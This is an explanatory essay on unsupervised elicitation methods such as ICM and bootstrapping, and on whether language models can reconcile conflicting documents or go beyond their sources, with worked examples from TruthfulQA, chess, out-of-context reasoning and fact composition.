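Suppose two problems each have two contradictory answers, which gives four claims to label. If we label them by truth, the model might predict each label with a probability of 0.9, and the logarithms of the probabilities add up to −0.42. An arbitrary labelling, where the model assigns each label a probability of 0.5, scores −2.77. But if we label all four claims "True", the model might predict each label from the other three with a probability of 0.95. This scores −0.21, which is higher than the score for the correct labels.

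The second part of the score, I(D), therefore counts contradictions. Wen and colleagues use very simple rules, for instance that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true. The full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets how much predictability matters compared with contradictions. Labelling everything "True" creates two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the penalty is 4.

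| Labels | P(D) | Penalty | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By truth | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| Arbitrary, without contradictions | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | −138.6 |
| All "True" | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

With α at 1, the penalty is large enough that the correct labels score highest. But Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30, and at any of these values "all true" would still score highest in our example. In practice too, maximising the score alone left many contradictions in the labels, so their program also removes contradictions directly.

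The program cannot try every possible set of labels, because even 100 claims have more than 10³⁰ of them. It begins with about eight randomly labelled claims. At each step, it picks a claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the current labels. If the new label contradicts another, the program tries every consistent combination for the two claims and keeps the one with the best score. It then accepts the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and decreases. A fall of 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance when T is 10 and a 14% chance when T is 1, so the search can move away from a poor start but accepts fewer falls later. The program can also change the labels of claims it has already labelled. The researchers then train the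 base model on the resulting labels.

Reversing every label would leave an equally regular pattern, as it would in the example of the five authors and seven claims and in contrast-consistent search. ICM can break this tie in two ways. It uses the words "True" and "False" as labels, which the model already understands from pre-training, and it allows at most one of several different answers to a problem to be true. In one test on TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, and the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

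### Results compared with human and benchmark labels

Wen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter base version for the other tasks. The table compares models that learned from different labels, and also includes contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Benchmark or crowd labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
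|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (crowd) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not given |

Without any examples or training, the models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, so ICM's gains were large. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM did about as well as training on the correct labels.

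On Alpaca, ICM did better than training on crowdworkers' labels. However, the right answer in this test was the majority view of four people, while each training label came from one person. So ICM came closer to the majority view than a model trained on individual opinions did.

The gender of a blog post's author is a matter of fact, but people find it hard to tell from the text. Five human annotators identified the male author only 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) can therefore bring out a model's ability at a task it does better than the people labelling the data.

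The researchers also tested ICM on a task they expected to be impossible. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because it can find only salient features, meaning those the model represents strongly, and nothing connects the sun with a poem's quality. For the same reason, ICM should find the truth only if truth is the most salient pattern in the data.

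In a larger experiment with the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a variant of ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model (a model that scores responses) on these labels and used its scores to train an assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The assistant's scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure quality by that model's standard and accuracy only indirectly.

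### Popular misconceptions as a test

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests models on 817 questions about popular misconceptions, so it might show whether a coherent set of judgements can correct false claims that many documents repeat. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse, and one explanation the paper considers is that they were better at learning the false answers from human text.

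If ICM marked the popular answers as true, it would get most of these questions wrong. Its 90.9% accuracy is therefore evidence against the idea that maximising coherence just returns the most popular view.

But the popular wrong answer to a TruthfulQA question may not be the most common answer in the documents most relevant to that question. Many websites list and debunk misconceptions. Suppose 70% of all documents that mention a myth repeat it, but 90% of those that raise it as a question debunk it. A model that matched the frequencies in the second group would answer correctly without going against the majority of those documents. The people tested also answered 94% of the questions correctly, so the misconceptions were not the majority view among them.

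The true answers are also worded differently from the false ones. *Judging by the cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. If true and false answers were equally common, an answer that opens with a negation would be 81% likely to be true. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that simple rules of this kind can reach 79.6% on a multiple-choice version without using the question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which introduces a newer version of the benchmark, acknowledges that a model shown all the options can do well by picking the odd one out. These shortcuts matter particularly for ICM, because wording that separates true answers from false ones also makes the labels easy to predict from one another.

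Another problem is that ICM's check for contradictions between TruthfulQA answers relied on the correct labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The rule required two answers to the same question to share a label whenever they shared one in the benchmark. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question asking for the biggest European city that does not host its national government. If a model can identify London as a capital but is unsure about Saint Petersburg, it can mark London false, and the rule then marks Saint Petersburg false too.

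This leak probably accounts for only part of the result, since Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule made ICM moderately worse on TruthfulQA. Still, the benchmark cannot show that ICM corrects a misconception shared by most of the documents on a question. Testing that would require questions about misconceptions that few documents debunk, with true and false answers worded alike.

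### How much simpler methods recover

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues examined which parts of ICM produce its gains. They tested simpler methods and measured how far each one closed the gap between the untrained model and one that had learned from correct labels.

Their simplest method put a few claims with random labels in the prompt and closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so the examples must have helped in some other way, probably by showing the model what the task was and how to answer. Much of ICM's apparent gain may therefore come from presenting the task better, which doesn't require the model to reconcile anything.

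The random labels were not enough for mathematics. On GSM8K, accuracy reached about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. To close this gap, the researchers used bootstrapping, which puts the model's own answers from one round into the prompt for the next. They also removed contradictions after each round by keeping the answer the model was most confident in. With prompting alone, these two steps together closed 83% to 100% of the gap. They closed 91% to 99% when the researchers also trained the model on the results.

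This method never calculates mutual predictability, but it may increase it indirectly because each round chooses labels that are probable given the earlier ones. Removing contradictions also helped on its own. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training on the model's first answers with contradictions removed worked nearly as well as training on correct labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original prompts ended with a stray space, which made the untrained models look worse than they were. In their own test on the blog posts, the untrained model scored about 75%, not the roughly 65% Wen and colleagues had reported. Learning from correct labels raised this only to about 78%. The model therefore had most of its advantage over the human annotators from the start.

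The methods' success also depended on the amount of data. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten points. The unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a model can learn something new from a large set of correct labels but not from its own labels.

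They could not reproduce ICM itself, although they used the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels to check against could not have known when to stop. They report that other researchers had similar trouble, although one of the original authors had replicated the findings with different code on the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

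### When another pattern is easier to find

The tasks so far favoured unsupervised methods, because truth was probably the most salient difference between the claims. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built harder tasks in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They used bootstrapping in place of ICM, which was too expensive to run, and also tested contrast-consistent search and several other probes, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B.

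In one experiment, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, which the researchers picked at random. This addition lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2, so the drop in accuracy seems to depend on how noticeable the added feature is.

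ICM's score would not prevent this. Suppose labelling our four claims by the professor's opinion lets the model predict each label with probability 0.97. The logarithms then add to −0.12, compared with −0.42 for the correct labels. The professor endorses only one answer to each problem, so these labels contain no contradictions either.

Farquhar and colleagues had found similar failures with contrast-consistent search, but with features they had inserted themselves. Canavan and colleagues also used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. In the statements they selected, political leaning (left-wing or right-wing) was unrelated to accuracy. They asked the model whether each statement was factually correct, but the answers matched political leaning better than accuracy with every method except one family of ensembles.

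This resembles the earlier example of a movement whose members all give the same answers. Knowing some of a person's political opinions helps to predict the others, while factual errors occur on both sides and are harder to predict from one another. A method that looks for predictable labels can therefore find the political division first, even when the prompt is about facts.

The same happened with comments on news sites. When the researchers asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods gave answers that matched whether it was toxic at least as well as whether it was explicit. Bootstrapping was the exception, although it had failed on the political statements.

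### Unbalanced data

Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of true and false claims, but someone without labels cannot know whether their own data are similarly balanced. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%.

The researchers expected the probes to fail when all the solutions were correct and when all were wrong. If every solution is wrong, for example, the texts that call a solution true are all false, and the texts that call it false are all true. Contrast-consistent search subtracts the average of each group, which should then remove the information about truth. The probes did clearly worse when all the solutions were correct. But when all were wrong, contrast-consistent search and a simpler probe did at least as well as on balanced data, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

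A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. In practice, nearly all the available examples would be harmless. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them distinguished malicious sequences from safe ones with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, because it did not use the unbalanced data, but only 0.67 with the smaller model.

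### Politics and morality

Some claims have no agreed answer, and a good method should give them middling scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as part of personal liberty. They then measured the share of the variation in a method's scores that came from the mathematics. This share would be near 100% if the political claims all received similar, middling scores, and 50% if the two kinds of claim had the same spread of scores.

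Every unsupervised method scored below 60% on this measure, including those that were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The methods were therefore about as confident about politics as about mathematics. Some of the probes had mainly learned to tell the two subjects apart. Canavan and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. It had turned contested opinions into a consistent position without any evidence that the position was true.

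ICM has also done well on moral questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to four base models. On everyday judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, its labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, and training on them worked about as well as training on human labels. On a second benchmark, ICM raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant or useful.

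"Accurate" here means agreeing with crowdworkers, and the second benchmark excludes questions on which the workers disagreed too much. The results are therefore good evidence that ICM can recover a widely shared moral view, but they do not show what it does when moral views conflict.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm the same 38 human rights for 213 groups of people. The error rate was 12.0% for the base models, 9.9% for the chat models and 4.1% with ICM. But for each right, the correct answer is the same for every group, so a method that makes answers more uniform has an advantage. One statement counted as correct is that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, which someone could reasonably deny if they read it as a description of current law.

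### Training on agreement for longer

Many 2026 studies concern reinforcement learning in which the rewards are computed from the model's own outputs. In the most common version, the model answers a problem many times, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that all such rewards strengthen the tendencies the model already has.

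Suppose a model gives its most likely answer to each problem 60% of the time and one other answer 40% of the time. Suppose also that the most likely answer is correct on 70% of the problems and the other answer is correct on the rest. At first, the model is right 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). If training makes it always give its most likely answer, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it now gets the other 30% of problems wrong every time, where it used to get them right 40% of the time.

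This resembles the requirement in Qiu and colleagues' theorem that the model's starting probabilities be close to the truth. It also explains how a model can improve without outside information, and why that improvement has a limit. He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell with every method they tried, and that the timing of the collapse depended mainly on the model. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, even when every answer the model initially favoured was wrong.

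Sharpening each problem separately would make accuracy level off rather than fall. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the fall to parameters that affect all the problems together. A model that answers every problem with the same number always agrees with itself, so a change towards that behaviour earns rewards on every problem at once, unlike a change that affects only one. Giving the same answer to everything resembles the "all true" labelling in ICM, which was also highly predictable and uninformative. The collapse followed this pattern in simulations, although adding more problems could also protect against it when sharpening on one problem carried over to others.

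### Adding some outside information

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies for the failures they had found. First, they combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some would track truth. They weighted each probe either by whether it agreed with the rest or by how well it did on an easy task with known answers, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. Second, they trained a single probe on both the consistency loss and the easy task, to steer it away from irrelevant features.

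Both helped in some cases but not reliably. Only the ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations avoided political leaning on the LIAR statements, and they did not avoid toxicity in the news comments. None of the methods solved overconfidence about politics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would most want to use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

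Outside information can also come from unreliable labels on the task itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a 0.5-billion-parameter model label pairs of chat responses, and aimed to train a 4-billion-parameter model as well as if it had learned from correct labels. They first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand, including unsupervised elicitation. The best method closed 23% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

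They then had teams of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods. One of the agents' methods closed 93% of the gap. It uses contrast-consistent search to find a direction in the strong model's activations, and uses the weak labels to decide which end of it means "better", since coherence alone doesn't settle that. It trains mostly on examples where the direction and the weak labels agree, and then adjusts the model so that its preference between two responses stays the same when their order changes. The agents could check their score an unlimited number of times, which may have inflated the result somewhat.

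Another of their methods closed 78% of the gap. Like Dawid and Skene's, it estimates the labeller's error rates, but it also uses the strong model's preferences as evidence. The researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, and accuracy rose by only half a point, which could be chance. The base model's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct the labels, possibly because the researchers had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B.

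## Whether the resulting judgements are new

The best evidence that a model can go beyond its documents comes from cases where its answers are more reliable than any single source, because researchers can compare the model with the best of its sources. Chess suits this comparison, since players already have ratings.

### Playing better than the players

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of game records from Lichess, a free chess website. They used about a billion games from 2023 and trained each network only on games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The records contained the moves and the result, but not the players' ratings, the rules or the position on the board.

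A network that predicted these games perfectly would play no better than its best source. Its probability for each move would be the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected result would be an average too, and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. (The proof assumes that each player is equally likely to have produced any given move.)

The improvement comes from how the program picks a move. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how strongly it favours the more likely moves. In the usual form, the program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position, and the rest split evenly over six mistakes. The program plays the right move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.25. Near zero it almost always plays the most popular move, which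 amounts to a vote among the players.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, based on 300 games each against the chess program Stockfish. The gain was concentrated in a few positions. For the network capped at 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea of a vote, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and they do not all make the same blunder.

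The network capped at 1500 did not outplay its sources. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players it learned from made errors that were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to measure, moves did vary less as the cap rose. However, the other two networks stopped at about 1500, so that rating may also be the limit for a network of this size.

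Most positions after about move 15 are unique, so the network could not always have chosen its move by counting the moves players had made in the same position. It had to infer from similar positions what such players would do. Even so, Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence of solutions beyond a human expert.

### Learning from specialists

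A vote fails when most authors share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to outperform its sources, which they call skill selection. It works when people write more about the subjects they know.

Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer is right on 30% of legal questions and 90% of cryptography questions. Across both subjects, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the documents on their own subject, then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the documents on either subject are right. A model that matches these frequencies will be right 78% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. If both wrote equally often about each subject, it would be right only 60% of the time.

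Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both of two authors in this way only if the average of

(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)

over the test questions is positive. Here r is how well an author does on a question, and g is the share of the documents on it that the author writes. In other words, the better author on a question must also tend to write more about it.

In the experiment, each simulated author knew only 1% or 10% of the invented facts. With enough authors who mostly kept to what they knew, the model became almost perfectly accurate. But the simulated authors' errors seem to have been random substitutions, so the experiment probably didn't test a shared misconception, which would be much harder to overcome. If 1% of authors know a fact and the rest all believe the same falsehood, the truth appears more often than the falsehood only if each misinformed author writes about it at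 most about a hundredth as often as each informed one. If 10% know it, the limit is a ninth. But believers in a conspiracy theory, for example, often write about it more than other people do.

### Inferring what no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can work out a fact when each document gives only one clue to it. They invented names for five real cities, such as "City 50337" for Paris. For each city, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of its distance or direction from known cities at least 2,000 km away. No single statement identifies City 50337, but together the statements fit only Paris.

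When the researchers asked for a city's real name, the models answered correctly 56% of the time, with none of the distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, suggests that some of this inference may happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. Once the model has identified City 50337 as Paris, it can predict thousands of distances from the geography it already knows.

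The other tasks had mixed results.

| Hidden fact | Each training document | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often a coin lands heads | A few flips | Low accuracy, though the models' probabilities usually showed which of two biases they had trained on |
| An arithmetic function | An input and its output | Most simple functions defined correctly, more complex ones often not |
| Which two functions produced the data | Three inputs and outputs from one of them, without its name | Poor, but better than the baseline |
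| The values of variables that are 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of several is odd or even | 80% probability on the correct values |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that the researchers gave to both.

Later studies found similar abilities and gaps. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) taught GPT-4o about three invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which replies in German, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed GPT-4o replies in one chatbot's style and asked it to name the chatbot. It could often identify Pangolin but not the others, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a model trained to give outdated names for birds began to behave as if it were the 19th century. For instance, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.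 *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to make risky choices and could then describe themselves as risky.

In most of these experiments, the clues agree. Paris fits all the distances for City 50337, apart from some random noise the researchers added, so the model doesn't have to reject any of them. Coin flips differ, but a coin that lands heads once and tails once doesn't contradict itself.

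The task with two functions comes closest to a conflict, because the same input can have different outputs in different documents. The models learned to produce both outputs in almost the right proportions and had some ability to name both functions. They kept both accounts, as we would expect if prediction preserves contradictions.

### Combining facts from different authors

A model has to take claims from different authors to reach a combination that nobody held. Abreu and colleagues tested this with claims that didn't conflict. In their invented world, one author might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another might know who governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died.

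Researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual authors knew. On two-step questions that no author could answer, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. More varied wording raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When the model could name the intermediate place before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%.

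Abreu and colleagues argue that models should learn to combine facts because it is simpler. A model could store the answer to each two-step question separately, or store each single fact once and learn a general procedure for linking them. The second takes less storage if the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to make up for the space the procedure needs. With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 single facts, it took less storage unless the procedure needed as much space as 25,500 facts. The model still got most of the new questions wrong, so training does not reliably find the more compact solution even when one exists.

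Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found the same weakness in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They taught several models, including GPT-4o, pairs of facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the facts but did no better than chance when asked to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. They did much better when they could write out the intermediate step.

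The models sometimes succeeded without that step if both facts were in the same document, or if one of them was a real fact from pre-training. In a test with one real fact, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. It recalled the real fact about 65% of the time, so it combined the facts in a little under a third of the cases where it had both.

Redwood Research reports in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* that newer models can combine two or three real facts without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues warn that success on real facts can be misleading, because the pre-training documents may have mentioned the facts together or stated the answer. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that models can learn to combine facts this way, but only with a lot of training data.

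*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) exam
ines whether training a model to predict every token teaches it to combine two facts. Zhang and Chen asked two-step questions whose intermediate step had never appeared in a two-step training example. Three existing network designs answered almost none of them correctly. Zhang and Chen then built networks that pass the intermediate answer back in as if it were a word. Most versions answered almost all the questions correctly when they were trained only on the final answers. When they were trained on every token, their accuracy rose and then fell, although they still remembered both facts.

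### When the documents conflict

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained a base model on conflicting documents. They invented 60 chatbots and gave each one two different descriptions, one attributed to the fictional news source TechNews and the other to the equally fictional BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source. The researchers varied how often these matched the TechNews descriptions, and then asked the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 about the other 20 chatbots.

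| Descriptions without a source that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

A base model can therefore settle a conflict by relying on the source with the better record, even when the question names no source. But it may have learned only that text without a source usually agrees with TechNews, which helps it predict such text. The experiment also made it give one source's description or the other's, so it could not produce a new combination of the two.

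Training can teach a model to do better than a majority vote when the conflicting texts are in its prompt. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to combine several proposed solutions to a problem. It used reinforcement learning, which, unlike ordinary pre-training, rewards a model for good results. The trained model beat majority voting on all four benchmarks, partly by recovering correct answers that only a minority of the solutions gave.

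Betz and Richardson's networks provide the closest we have to direct evidence that a model can form a combination of beliefs that nobody held. Self-training made the networks' beliefs more consistent when the simulated authors disagreed, but this does not show whether the final set of beliefs differed from each author's.

A direct test could use the example of the three authors and the pay rise. Researchers would write thousands of documents on invented subjects, in which most authors accept each premise but every author rejects the conclusion. They would train a base model on these documents, then ask it about the conclusion without naming an author. The model would reject the conclusion if it followed the vote on each claim, but accept it if it reasoned from the premises most authors accept. The researchers would also have to vary how reliable the authors are, because that affects whether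 the conclusion is probably true.

No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind. If a model rejected the conclusion, the result would be hard to interpret, since models often fail to combine facts from separate documents even when nothing conflicts. Researchers would need a comparison set of documents without the contradictions.

### Whether anything is added

One could object that neither a vote nor an inference creates anything new, because both only rearrange what the documents contain. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, supports part of this objection, since it implies that no calculation on a set of documents can yield more information about the world than the documents already hold.

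However, a judgement can contain more information than any one document without containing more than all of them together. Suppose three independent authors are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. One author's answer provides 0.28 bits of information about the truth, and the majority's answer provides almost twice as much, 0.52 bits. The three separate answers together provide 0.59 bits, because they also show whether the authors were unanimous.

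The objection also leaves out the work needed to draw a conclusion. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer learns nothing from a mathematical proof, because it could already have derived everything that follows from the axioms, but an observer with limited computing power does learn from one.

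Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. By this measure, computation can create information. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine how cells on a grid live and die. An unlimited observer could apply the rules, but a limited one can predict the grid better by learning about the moving shapes that emerge, which are not described in the rules. Epiplexity does not measure truth, though, and a coherent falsehood also has structure that a model can learn.

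Reconciling a contradiction can also require an assumption that is not in the documents, such as that authors are usually right. The resulting judgement then goes beyond the documents, but the assumption is not extra evidence that the judgement is true.

### A proof that no document held

Models now reach important results that were in none of their training documents. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).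 Because the hypothesis follows from long-established axioms, an observer with unlimited computing power would have learned nothing from the proof, but mathematicians had been looking for one for 167 years.

The difficulty in the work described in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) was finding a derivation, not deciding which of several accounts to believe, so it did not test what pre-training does with conflicting documents. Alpöge, quoted there, reports guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Claude had also received training beyond predicting text.

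The computer checking matters most. Lean rejects an invalid step no matter how many documents contain it. Checking also makes rare successes useful. If a model finds a valid step in only 1% of its attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, the same model would almost always give a wrong answer, and a vote among its answers would probably discard the correct one. No program can check the date of a dukedom in this way, so a model that has read conflicting dates has to rely on the documents.
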